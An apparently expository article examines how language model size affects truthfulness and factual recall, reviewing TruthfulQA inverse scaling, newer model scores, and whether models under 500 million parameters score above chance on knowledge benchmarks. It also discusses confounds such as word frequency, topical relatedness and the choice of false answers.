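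One objection is that the test was designed to make GPT-3 answer wrongly. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on its 175-billion-parameter version and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The filtering was bound to lower the largest GPT-3 model's score relative to smaller models' scores.

The filtering doesn't account for the whole decline. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 to 0.284 between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. In GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used in the filtering, it fell from 0.384 to 0.287. Both drops are nearly four-fifths as large as on the full set. But Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions after seeing which earlier questions GPT-3 got wrong, so these questions weren't entirely independent of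 GPT-3.

The best evidence for imitation comes from control questions, made by changing one to three words of the originals. GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Truthfulness on the control questions rose with model size in every family, so the form of the questions can't explain why larger models did worse on the originals. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores.

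### What Gopher showed

In December 2021, the AI laboratory DeepMind described Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and smaller models trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. The larger models scored higher on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which each question has 2 to 13 options and one correct answer. Random guessing would score 22.6% on average, and the margin of error around that score is about 2.9 points.

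| Parameters | Lin and colleagues' prompt, options not shown | DeepMind's prompt, options not shown | DeepMind's prompt, options shown | Options shown, with ten worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 22.5% | 20.4% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| 7.1 billion | 25.3% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| 280 billion | 27.3% | 25.3% | 29.5% | 43.7% |

The largest model scored highest in every column, and the two smaller ones were never clearly above chance. The gain appeared between 7 and 280 billion parameters, and without examples it was only 2 to 7 points. The 43.7% is hard to compare with the other scores because Lin and colleagues intended the test to be run without examples and suspected that scores with examples would overstate a model's truthfulness. On another multiple-choice task about misconceptions, the Gopher family scored 48% at 44 million parameters, 50% at 1.4 billion, 54% at 7.1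 billion and 62% at 280 billion.

Gopher's scores rose with size while GPT-3's fell, possibly because Gopher's training text was more heavily filtered for quality. Lin and colleagues later reported that Anthropic's models and OpenAI's InstructGPT models also improved at the largest sizes, but slowly. A straight-line extrapolation gave an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters a score of only 48%. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt encouraging honest answers. Without that training, its scores fell with size, as GPT-3's had. *WebGPT* (2021) found that when GPT-3 models could search the web, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose with size.

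### Newer models

By 2024, larger base models usually did better on TruthfulQA than smaller ones, although the gains were uneven. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives these scores for three families:

| Family | Up to 3 billion | 7 to 9 billion | 14 to 32 billion | 70 to 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 40.2, 3B: 48.9 | 7B: 56.4 | 14B: 58.4, 32B: 57.8 | 72B: 60.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6B: 36.2 | 9B: 45.3 | 27B: 40.1 | |
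| Llama 3 | | 8B: 44.0 | | 70B: 45.6 |

Qwen2.5 gained about 16 points from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters but only 4 from 7 to 72 billion. Llama 3 gained 1.6 points from 8 to 70 billion, while its score on the MMLU exam questions rose by 12.9. Gemma 2's drop at 27 billion may be due to an error in the testing, because that model also scored 20 points below the 9-billion one on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Model family mattered more than size here, since Qwen2.5's 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than Llama 3 70B.

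Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looked for the size at which the trend reverses in 63 base models from 16 families. Amin compared TruthfulQA with HellaSwag, the test of plausible next sentences, on which accuracy rises steadily with size. In most families, as the models got larger, TruthfulQA scores at first fell while HellaSwag scores rose, but above a certain size both rose. The estimated turning point was 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, 1.7 billion for the multilingual BLOOM family and 7 billion for Falcon. TruthfulQA scores did not fall in this way for Phi and Qwen3, whose developers selected their training text more carefully. Amin credits the careful selection but notes that other parts of the training also changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

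The individual turning points are rough estimates. For Pythia, Amin estimates 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest Pythia model. Across all eight Pythia sizes, the correlation between the two tests was −0.989. With a correlation that close to −1, any rise among the largest models was probably small, so the Pythia results are better evidence of the fall than of the recovery.

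In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the test's creators reported in January 2025 that the most capable models now often scored highest and that inverse scaling no longer held even for base models. Post-training raises scores further, as base models still scored well below post-trained models of similar general ability. The creators weren't sure whether the same trend held when base models wrote their own answers.

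They also replaced the multiple-choice test because it could be solved without knowing the facts. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, which made the correct one stand out. On 256 of the questions, always picking the odd one out scores 73%, compared with 22% for guessing. The new version has one true and one false answer, matched in length and format where possible. Model scores on the two versions were closely correlated, which suggests that few models had relied on this strategy. The creators also note that nearly all models scored higher on the new version, but this is weaker evidence, since guessing now scores 50%. They judged that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, was probably close to human performance.

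More recent figures are based on other scoring methods. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports accuracies of 67.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 67.2% for DeepSeek V3, 66.9% for Doubao 1.5 Pro and 65.0% for QwQ-Plus under its own system. By that measure, these models are far from solving the test, but their scores can't be compared with the human 94%.

### Revising an answer after a false claim

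Larger models also aren't reliably better at resisting a false claim in the prompt, which is a different skill from avoiding misconceptions learned in training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then asked again after telling each model that a named news source had given a particular answer. The source's answer was the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.

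Call the model's first answer P₁, its second P₂, the true value T and the source's claim C. Then

update = |P₁ − P₂|

improvement = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

Truth discernment is the rank correlation between a claim's improvement, meaning how much closer it is to the true value than the model's first answer, and how far the model moves towards the claim. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the true value is 100 and the model first answers 150. A claim of 100 has an improvement of 50, and a claim of 300 has an improvement of −150. A discerning model moves further towards 100 than towards 300. A score of zero means that the size of the model's updates is unrelated to whether the claims are helpful.

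Ashkinaze and colleagues compared four pairs of larger and smaller models. They also measured how often a model kept a correct first answer after hearing a false claim.

| Smaller and larger model | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 0.001, 0.08 | 66%, 87% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.048, 0.08 | 75%, 83% |
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 0.13, 0.22 | 75%, 92% |
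| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.16, −0.007 | 56%, 54% |

They conclude that larger models generally have better truth discernment. But all three pairs of models that support this come from OpenAI, which hasn't published their sizes. In the only pair with known sizes, the larger model did worse.

The larger Qwen2.5 model could have scored lower without having less knowledge. If a model's first answers are all correct and it then adopts every claim it is given, its largest updates follow the worst claims, and its truth discernment is −1. A model that starts with more correct answers but abandons them just as easily can therefore score lower. This may be what happened with Qwen2.5 14B, which kept its correct answers about as rarely as the 7B model. It would also explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept only 53% of its correct answers, had the lowest truth discernment of all 13 models, at −0.25,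 despite being the best model on the new TruthfulQA.

### When size should help

For a model that only imitates text, what matters is how often the text gives the true answer. Suppose that q is the share of relevant passages that do so, and s measures how closely the model has learned this share, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). In a simple two-answer case, the share of probability on the true answer is

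50% + s × (q − 50%)

If 90% of passages are right, a small model with s = 0.2 assigns the truth a probability of 58%, and a larger one with s = 0.9 assigns it 86%. If only 30% are right, the probabilities are 46% and 32%. The larger model is further from 50% in both cases, but it is closer to the truth only when most of the passages are right. Experiments that train small models on consistent falsehoods test this idea more directly.

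Myths and their corrections tend to appear in different places, however, so a model's answer rarely depends only on which is more common. A model that has learned the difference between a medical reference page and a conspiracy forum can answer differently in each setting. The largest GPT-3 model was truthful on 12.5% of TruthfulQA's questions when the prompt imitated a conspiracy theorist and on 58.1% when the prompt asked for careful, literal answers, although much of that gain came from declining to answer. Larger models should be better at making such distinctions, which should make prompts and post-training more effective and may be why scores on misconceptions eventually rise with size.

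Accuracy should rise with model size on capitals, dates and other facts that most text states correctly, even without a special prompt or post-training. On popular myths, base models may get worse with size before they get better, and the size at which they start to improve depends on their training text. If nearly all of that text repeats the same error, adding parameters alone should make a model more likely to repeat it.

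## Whether models under 500 million parameters beat chance

Pythia-160M completes a plain factual sentence correctly about one time in eight. Fouilhé and colleagues measured this with openings such as "The capital of Poland is", leaving out the false statement that comes first in their main experiments. They wanted to know why small models so often repeat such statements. A model may do so because it is following the prompt or because it hasn't learned the correct answer.

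The 2,146 facts cover 218 capitals, 532 athletes' sports, 500 book authors, 500 company headquarters, 203 company founders and 193 official languages. Pythia's overall accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion, and the Qwen3 base models' accuracy rose from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion. Even 13% is far above chance, because the model has to write the answer itself and random guessing would almost never succeed.

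Results differed greatly between relations. Every GPT-2 model and every Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% on book authors, while models with at least 1.4 billion parameters scored 85% or more on capitals and official languages. This difference fits the frequency account, since text mentions a country's capital far more often than it mentions a typical book's author.

Part of the 13% may not reflect knowledge of particular facts, because the 532 athletes share only 33 different answers and a model that names the same popular sport every time will sometimes be right. Repeating a common answer can't explain everything small models recall, though, because SmolLM2-135M correctly answered nearly half of the easiest questions in Li's test, and those questions have many different answers.

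### Choosing between a true and a false answer

Fouilhé and colleagues also compared the log-probability of each true answer with that of a randomly chosen false one, using the same openings. Every model scored at least 50% on every relation, including book authors. They conclude that even the models that can't produce the right name assign it a higher probability than a wrong one.

A score of at least 50% isn't necessarily above chance. On 500 pairs, 95% of models that guess at random would score between 45.6% and 54.4%. On the 193 official languages, the range is 42.9% to 57.1%. A score of 52% on book authors would be above 50% but could still be the result of guessing. The paper plots the individual scores and states only the 50% minimum.

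Four of the 31 models have fewer than 500 million parameters (GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M), and all four scored at least 50% on every one of the six relations. A model that guesses would do this only about 2% of the time, because it reaches 50% on any one relation about half the time. The four models' results aren't independent, since they answered the same questions and learned from similar text. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the results as a group, though it could explain the result on any single relation.

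The recall scores also suggest that Pythia-160M beats chance. If it picks the true answer for the 13% of facts it can recall and guesses the rest, it should score about 56.5% over all 2,146 pairs. Guessing alone would usually give 47.9–52.1%. The estimate is too high if much of the recall comes from giving the same answer for every athlete. A model that always picks football gets the footballers right, but it gets other athletes wrong whenever football is the false answer.

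The Romanian quiz and BEAR leave less doubt because they give exact scores, and the smallest Neurograf and OPT models scored well above chance on them.

### Exam and common-sense questions

Hugging Face's model card, *SmolLM2-135M*, reports the model's scores on a wider range of tasks. The prompts contained no worked examples, and MMLU was tested in the cloze format. The table compares these scores with those of three models of similar size and one larger model.

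The GPT-2 and Pythia figures come from CodeSOTA's *Small English language models*, which copied them from *Hymba* (2024), a paper on a new design for small models. FriendliAI, which hosts models, reproduces the model card with the figures for SmolLM-360M, from the series that preceded SmolLM2. The second column shows where 95% of guessing models would score, given the number of questions in each benchmark's standard evaluation set, from 500 for OpenBookQA to 14,042 for MMLU.

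| Benchmark and options | Range for guessing | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | SmolLM-135M | SmolLM2-135M | SmolLM-360M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | | about 10 billion | 300 billion | 600 billion | 2 trillion | 600 billion |
| ARC, school science (4) | 23.5–26.5% | 31.1% | 31.9% | 42.4% | 43.9% | 50.1% |
| MMLU, exam subjects (4) | 24.3–25.7% | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 34.4% |
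| OpenBookQA, elementary science (4) | 21.2–28.8% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 34.0% | 34.6% | |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 17.8–22.2% | | | 32.7% | 33.9% | 35.3% |
| HellaSwag, next sentence (4) | 24.2–25.8% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks (2) | 47.7–52.3% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Winogrande, filling a blank (2) | 47.2–52.8% | 49.7% | 49.5% | 51.3% | 51.3% | |

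SmolLM2-135M scores clearly above chance on every benchmark except Winogrande. Its lead on MMLU is only 6.5 points, but that is about nine times the margin of error for a test with so many questions. After the earlier correction for guessing, its scores of 31.5% on MMLU and 43.9% on ARC are equivalent to answering about 9% and 25% of the questions correctly without guessing.

The same model scored only 4.1% on TriviaQA, which tests free recall. The version trained to follow instructions did worse than the base model at choosing among listed answers, scoring 37.3% on ARC and 29.3% on MMLU.

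Even the older models beat guessing on most of these tests. GPT-2 small scored 26.3% on MMLU, just above the range expected from guessing, and 31.1% on ARC, well above it. The small margin on MMLU could easily come from something other than knowledge, such as a slight tendency for the correct options to have more familiar wording.

On Winogrande, a model must decide which of two people or things mentioned in a sentence fits a later blank. CodeSOTA ranks eleven models with 111 to 160 million parameters, and their scores run from 49.5% to 53.2%. The highest two, OPT-125M and MobileLLM-125M, score just above the range expected from a single model that guesses. But the Bonferroni correction for testing eleven models raises the upper limit to about 54%, and none of them reaches it.

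### Size or training text

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are nearly the same size, but Pythia was trained on about 30 times as much text. Their scores differ by only 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.8 on ARC, well within the noise. The additional ordinary text doesn't appear to have helped.

SmolLM-135M has slightly fewer parameters than Pythia-160M and was trained on twice as much text, but it scored 10.5 points higher on ARC and 11.6 higher on HellaSwag. The extra text can't explain gains that large, since a 30-fold increase did nothing. Hugging Face took much of SmolLM's training text from web pages selected for their educational value, and that selection probably matters more than the amount of text. Such pages also resemble the questions in ARC, so the gain may be larger there than on other kinds of facts. The network design also changed, which may explain part of the improvement.

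Different sources can report different scores for the same model. SmolLM-135M scored 42.4% on ARC in Hugging Face's test and 44.0% in *Hymba*'s. A gap of one or two points between columns therefore means little, but a gap of ten points is meaningful.

The SmolLM models can be compared more directly, because Hugging Face tested them all and trained the 135- and 360-million-parameter versions on the same 600 billion tokens. The larger version scored 7.7 points higher on ARC and 4.2 higher on MMLU. The 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 was trained on more than three times as much text, with a new mixture, but scored only 1.5 points higher on ARC and 1.3 higher on MMLU than the SmolLM of the same size. Once the training text is good, a model this small seems to gain more from extra parameters than from extra tokens.

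This is clearest on TriviaQA, where SmolLM-135M scored 4.3% and SmolLM2-135M, which was trained on more text, scored 4.1%. SmolLM2-360M scored 16.9%. It was also trained on twice as much text as SmolLM2-135M, but more text had not improved recall at 135 million parameters.

Differences in fluency don't explain these gaps. CodeSOTA had small models complete 100 sentences, and a much larger model judged whether each result was grammatical and complete. GPT-2 small, SmolLM-135M and SmolLM2-135M each passed 90 times, yet GPT-2 scores 13 points lower than SmolLM2 on school science.

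### Pairs that only the context can decide

In most of these tests, a small model can do fairly well by learning which words tend to go together. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) presents a test designed to prevent this. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target is plausible after only one of the contexts. The table shows one item from the test with invented log-probabilities.

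| Context | "The piano is right of Ali." | "The piano is left of Ali." |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. | −10.2 | −12.4 |
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right. | −10.6 | −12.1 |

If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on Ali's right. Call the two contexts C₁ and C₂, and the targets that fit them T₁ and T₂. The model earns half a point for each of these conditions it meets:

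log P(T₁ | C₁) > log P(T₁ | C₂)

log P(T₂ | C₂) > log P(T₂ | C₁)

The invented model meets both conditions, since −10.2 is higher than −10.6 and −12.1 is higher than −12.4. It also gives "right" a higher probability than "left" whichever way Ali turns, but this doesn't affect the result, because each comparison is between two scores for the same sentence.

A context that makes both targets more probable doesn't help either. If the first context did this, the model would meet the first condition and fail the second, which earns half a point. A model also averages 50% if its probabilities don't depend on the context, or if they are always higher with the same context.

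Word associations help little. Ivanova and colleagues tried a baseline that adds up a numerical representation of each word and picks the context most similar to the target, and it scored 39%. Many of the paired contexts contain the same words in a different order, for example to change who pays whom a salary, so their sums are identical.

EWoK measures everyday understanding more than memory for facts, so a small model could know many capitals and still fail. Its 4,374 items cover 11 domains, including social relations, materials and spatial relations, and a model has to combine general knowledge with information from the context. Among the 20 models of 1.3 to 70 billion parameters in the original study, the best scored 80%, compared with 95% for people. The average was 86% on social interactions but only 62% on spatial relations.

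### Models trained on a child's share of text

Most EWoK results for models below 500 million parameters come from BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train language models on about as much text as a child might encounter. Its main track allows 100 million words, a tiny fraction of SmolLM2's training data.

Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on 92 million words of French. It chose the grammatical sentence in 86% of pairs on QFrBLiMP, a test of Quebec French grammar. On 2,200 EWoK items, it scored 50.95%, which is within the range expected from guessing (47.9–52.1%).

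They then trained on Wikipedia pages chosen to match EWoK's subjects and made other changes to the training text, which gave 50.59%. Putting a short list of French–English word pairs before each item gave 49.86%, and a long list gave 50.59%. Retrieving relevant passages and adding them to the prompt gave 50.95% again. No domain rose clearly above chance under any of these conditions.

One score, 52.32%, fell outside the 95% range for guessing. It came from a separate experiment with a model that was given 38 million words of the selected Wikipedia text but none of the other changes. Wasserman and Beauchemin report nine EWoK scores, and if nine guessing models took the test independently, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one fell outside its 95% range. The experiment is worth repeating, but its result doesn't establish that the extra text helped.

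A bigger problem for interpreting this result is that the items appear to have been in English, since Wasserman and Beauchemin expected a French model to score near chance on the official English tests, and a list of French–English word pairs would make little sense with French items. The model may have failed because it couldn't process the contexts, so its scores are weak evidence about what 125 million parameters can store.

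English models trained on similar amounts of text did little better. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), most submissions scored near 50% on EWoK, and the best reached 58.4%. That score is outside the range for guessing on any test with more than about 140 items, so at least one model had probably learned something. The organizers suggest that the training text many teams used may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests.

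In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on even less text. They used transcripts of what 20 English-speaking families said around their young children, about 2.8 million tokens altogether. They tested two designs, GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, in two sizes each, and averaged the results of five training runs. They kept only test items whose words all occurred in the transcripts, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the failures.

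| Model | Parameters | Grammar (Zorro) | COMPS | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 mini | 39 million | 62.7% | 50.4% | 50.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| GPT-BERT small | 30 million | 63.6% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-BERT base | 119 million | 67.0% | 50.9% | 50.0% |

All three tests have two options, so guessing would score about 50%. COMPS measures whether a model applies information about a category to a new member. For example, if the text says that an invented creature is a kind of dog, the model should assign a higher probability to the creature barking. The larger models did better on grammar, but having three or four times as many parameters made no difference on EWoK.

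Feng and colleagues also trained the same models on 10 to 200 million words of simple conversations written by GPT-4. Scores on all four of their benchmarks, including EWoK, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so small size alone doesn't keep a model of about 125 million parameters at chance on EWoK. None of these studies tested a model of that size trained on as much text as SmolLM2, so they don't show how far its score could rise.

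### Flat scores in mathematics

The result least favorable to larger models comes from *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025), which tested OPT and Pythia models with 70 million to 30 billion parameters on 250 four-option mathematics questions from MMLU. Accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, although the models' prediction error on the questions fell by 31% as size increased. Accuracy on arithmetic problems did improve with size, from 2.4% to 31%.

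The seven OPT models answered 48 to 51 of 250 four-option questions correctly, or 19.2% to 20.4%. If models guessed, 95% of them would score between 19.6% and 30.4%, so the OPT scores are around the bottom of that range. These results are too weak to support Marín's conclusions that the models are biased towards wrong answers and that adding parameters beyond 1 or 2 billion improves little on tasks that depend on knowledge.

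The best and worst of the seven models' scores differ by only 1.2 points. If the models had guessed independently, the gap would typically be about 7 points, so they must have given largely the same answers. The simplest explanation is that nearly all of them picked the same option letter every time and that this letter was correct for about a fifth of the questions.

Marín doesn't specify whether the models chose a letter or were scored on the text of each answer, so this explanation can't be confirmed. It does match Pythia-6.7B's results on school science, which were at chance with letters but far above chance in cloze format. If the mathematics test used letters, its flat scores reflect the models' inability to answer by letter.

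Another experiment in the same paper adds to the doubt. Before altering the models' internals, Marín recorded MMLU scores of 50.0% for OPT-2.7B and 43.8% for OPT-6.7B, more than twice their scores in the main test. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so it may have used only 16 questions.

The subject also limits what we can conclude from the result, because questions from college mathematics and abstract algebra usually require working something out, and a model that had memorized every relevant definition could still get them wrong. On MMLU as a whole, in cloze format, accuracy rises with model size within the SmolLM family, even below 500 million parameters.

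### Asking a very small model for a verdict

Small models do worst when they have to say in words whether a statement is true. In *Do Language Models Know What Words Mean?*, Wang tested GPT-2 small on definitions of 713 phrases such as "bad debt". Wang asked the model whether a phrase had a certain definition, then compared the total probability it gave to words like "true" and "yes" with the total for words like "false" and "no".

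GPT-2 accepted only 10.2% of the correct definitions. It rejected 97.6% of the definitions with "not" added and 92.5% of those attached to a different phrase with a similar meaning. Its high scores on false statements come from rejecting almost everything. When the definition was correct, the answer words together had only about 1.5% of the probability, so the model was unlikely to respond with a verdict at all.

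GPT-2's balanced accuracy is 53.9% when the false statements contain "not". That is above chance for a model this biased, but GPT-2 could achieve it by associating "not" with "false", regardless of what the phrases mean. When the false statements instead attach the definitions to similar phrases, it is 51.4%. A model that accepts so few statements would score between about 48.5% and 51.5% by guessing, so this result is just inside the range for chance.

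Adding two solved examples to the prompt, one true and one false, reversed GPT-2's bias. It then accepted 99.7% of the correct definitions and rejected 0.3% of the mismatched ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. Gemma-7B's bias reversed in nearly the same way, so size alone doesn't prevent the reversal. Llama 3 8B's bias didn't reverse, and the model reached about 65% with the examples.

Wasserman and Beauchemin found a similar instability in their French models on yes-no questions from BoolQ. One version answered "non" to 97.6% of them, while another of the same size, with different training text and a different tokenizer, answered "oui" to 66.6%. On a group of translated tasks that depended on single-word answers, rebuilding a model from the same sentences in a different order lowered the score from 51.0% to 46.1%. The usual range for chance allows for luck in the choice of questions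 but not in training, so for models this small, a lead of a few points in one training run is weaker evidence than that range suggests.

### Results below 500 million parameters

The table includes only models known to have fewer than 500 million parameters. The range is where 95% of models would score if they guessed at random. It is blank for free recall and where the number of items is unknown.

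| Source | Model | Task | Options and chance level | Score | Range for guessing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Six relations | free recall, near 0% | 13% | | Above chance |
| | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160M and 410M | Book authors | free recall, near 0% | 0% | | Not above chance |
| | The same four models | Six relations, true against false answer | 2 options, 50% | at least 50% on each | ±4.2 to ±7.1 points | Probably above chance overall, unclear for each relation |
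| Rotaru | Neurograf, 160M | Romanian quiz | 4 options, 25% | 35.9% | 22.3–27.7% | Above chance |
| Wiland and colleagues | OPT-125M | BEAR | about 23 options, 4.7% | 16.4% | 4.2–5.2% | Above chance |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM2-135M | ARC | 4 options, 25% | 43.9% | 23.5–26.5% | Above chance |
| | | MMLU, cloze | 4 options, 25% | 31.5% | 24.3–25.7% | Above chance |
| | | CommonsenseQA | 5 options, 20% | 33.9% | 17.8–22.2% | Above chance |
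| | | Winogrande | 2 options, 50% | 51.3% | 47.2–52.8% | At chance |
| CodeSOTA | GPT-2 small | MMLU, cloze | 4 options, 25% | 26.3% | 24.3–25.7% | Barely above chance |
| Marín | OPT-125M and 350M, Pythia-70M and 160M | MMLU mathematics | 4 options, 25% | 19–20% | 19.6–30.4% | Not above chance |
| Wasserman and Beauchemin | French GPT-2, 125M | EWoK | 2 options, 50% | 49.9–51.0% | 47.9–52.1% | At chance, but probably tested in English |
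| Feng and colleagues | GPT-2 small, child-directed speech | EWoK | 2 options, 50% | 50.1% | | At chance |
| Wang | GPT-2 small | True-false judgement, similar phrases | 2 answers, 50% | 51.4% | 48.5–51.5% | At chance |

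## What an above-chance score can come from besides knowledge of the fact

A model that scores well above the range for guessing has learned something that favours the true answers, but not necessarily the facts being tested. A model that gives "Warsaw" a higher probability than "London" after "The capital of Poland is" may have learned that Warsaw is the capital, or only that text about Poland often mentions Warsaw. The false answer may also be one that almost any model would give a lower probability than the true one.

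### Common words

A model that ignores the question and always favours the more common word would wrongly pick "London" on the Polish pair. If the test also asked about the United Kingdom, with "Warsaw" as the false answer, the model would pick "London" again and be right. On a test that includes both versions of every pair, it would score exactly 50%, so word frequency can't explain a higher score.

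The balance fails when many questions share an answer. The test that Fouilhé and colleagues used covers 532 athletes but only 33 sports. Suppose that 40% of the athletes played football and that each false answer came at random from the 32 incorrect sports. A model that chose football whenever it was an option and otherwise guessed would be right on every pair about a footballer and nearly half of the rest, or about 69% overall. The PMI score, which subtracts an answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt, would remove most of this advantage.

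### Words that go together

A model may also favour a word because it fits the topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this with 154 English sentence openings, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". Each opening has one typical ending (doctor), two unusual but possible ones (patient and guest), and two impossible ones (medication and stamp). Of the last four, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic. Each item compares a possible ending with an impossible one, and a model passes if it gives the sentence with the possible ending a higher probability.

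The table shows how often five base models did so. If they guessed, 95% of their scores would fall between about 42% and 58%.

| Model | Doctor or stamp | Doctor or medication | Patient or stamp | Patient or medication | Guest or stamp | Guest or medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 98.7% | 90.3% | 97.4% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 35.5% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 95.5% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 69.0% | 68.4% | 27.7% |
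| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 31.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93.5% | 97.4% | 72.9% | 74.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 79.4% | 77.4% | 38.7% |

In the last column, where only the impossible ending fits the topic, the model with 135 million parameters is right about a third of the time. Its scores in the first two columns therefore don't show that it has learned that stamps and medicines can't discover anything. Larger models do no better in the last column, and none of those in the main comparison scored above 43%.

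The five models are sensitive to something besides relatedness, because they still score between 68% and 79% when both endings fit the topic or neither does. It could be the difference between possible and impossible events, or word frequency. In a statistical analysis of the individual items, Michaelov and colleagues found that frequency, relatedness and typicality each affected the models' choices separately. Including word frequency improved the fit most.

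In the Pythia family, larger models generally did better on every comparison except "guest or medication". Accuracy on "doctor or stamp" rose from 75.5% at 14 million parameters to 98.7% at 160 million and 100% at 1.4 billion. At the same three sizes, accuracy was 56.1%, 71.6% and 77.4% on "guest or stamp", and 29.7%, 32.9% and 25.2% on "guest or medication".

Pythia also includes versions of its models from before any training. In the eight sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these untrained models picked the possible ending over the impossible one in only 37–45% of pairs. Their parameters are random, so these scores can't reflect knowledge. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, which favours sentences with fewer tokens, and the impossible endings may be shorter. Testing an untrained model takes little compute and can reveal such quirks in a set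 of pairs.

These results show that a score above 90% can drop below chance when the false answer fits the topic better than the true one. They don't show how much relatedness helps on capitals or dates, because the sentences are about events and all the impossible ones give an object a role that only a living thing can have.

### Which false answer the test uses

A model can pass or fail on the same fact depending on which false answer is paired with the true one. For example, a model might continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at a probability of 0.20, "Canberra" at 0.15, "Melbourne" at 0.03 and "Lima" at 0.0001. It gets the pair right if the false answer is Melbourne or Lima, but wrong if it is Sydney.

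For most of their work on capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues made false statements by pairing each country with the capitals of all the others. The test therefore never offers Sydney as the capital of Australia, because Sydney isn't a capital. Using only capitals rules out absurd answers, but most of the false answers have little to do with the country in question. A model could do very well by learning roughly which part of the world each city is in.

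This weakens the conclusion of Fouilhé and colleagues that small models favour a book's true author even when they can't name that author. Even if the scores on authors are really above chance, a model could get such scores without having learned who wrote each book, by using what it has learned about the book or the name to match a French title with a French name, or a title that sounds like science fiction with a science fiction writer.

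Difficult false answers can distort results too. If researchers choose ones that a particular model tends to mistake for true, the test is biased against that model, as TruthfulQA's filtered questions were against GPT-3. It is fairer to choose them by a rule that doesn't depend on any model, such as using a country's largest non-capital city as the false answer to a question about its capital.

### Falsehoods that come in many forms

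A model can give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one just because the false answers are more varied. Suppose that half of the passages on a question give the true answer and the other half are spread evenly over N false answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.5/N. If N is 2 or more, the true answer is more probable than any single false one, although the false answers combined are just as probable as the true one.

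The true answer doesn't even need half of the passages. If its share is q, it wins each pair as long as

q > (1 − q)/N, or equivalently q > 1/(N + 1)

With 12 false forms, it wins every pair if it appears in just 8% of the passages.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the false forms:

family share = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false 1) + … + P(false N))

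For the model that copies frequencies, the family share is 0.5 / (0.5 + N × 0.5/N), which is 0.5 for any N. A family share above 50% therefore means the model gives more weight to the truth than its training text does.

Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 2x + 11 where the answer should be 2x + 15. A program listed all the possible wrong solutions, an average of 12 per problem, including those that never appeared in training.

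In the table, the pair accuracy and the third column compare the correct solution only with the wrong solution from the training data. The third column gives the correct solution's share of the sum of the two solutions' probabilities.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Share against one wrong solution | Family share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% |
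| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% |

The 86-million-parameter model favours correct solutions, but by much less than its pair accuracy suggests. Its family share is 9 points above 50%, while its pair accuracy is 37 points above. In the three smaller models, pair accuracy is between 72% and 89%, but the family share shows no preference for correct solutions.

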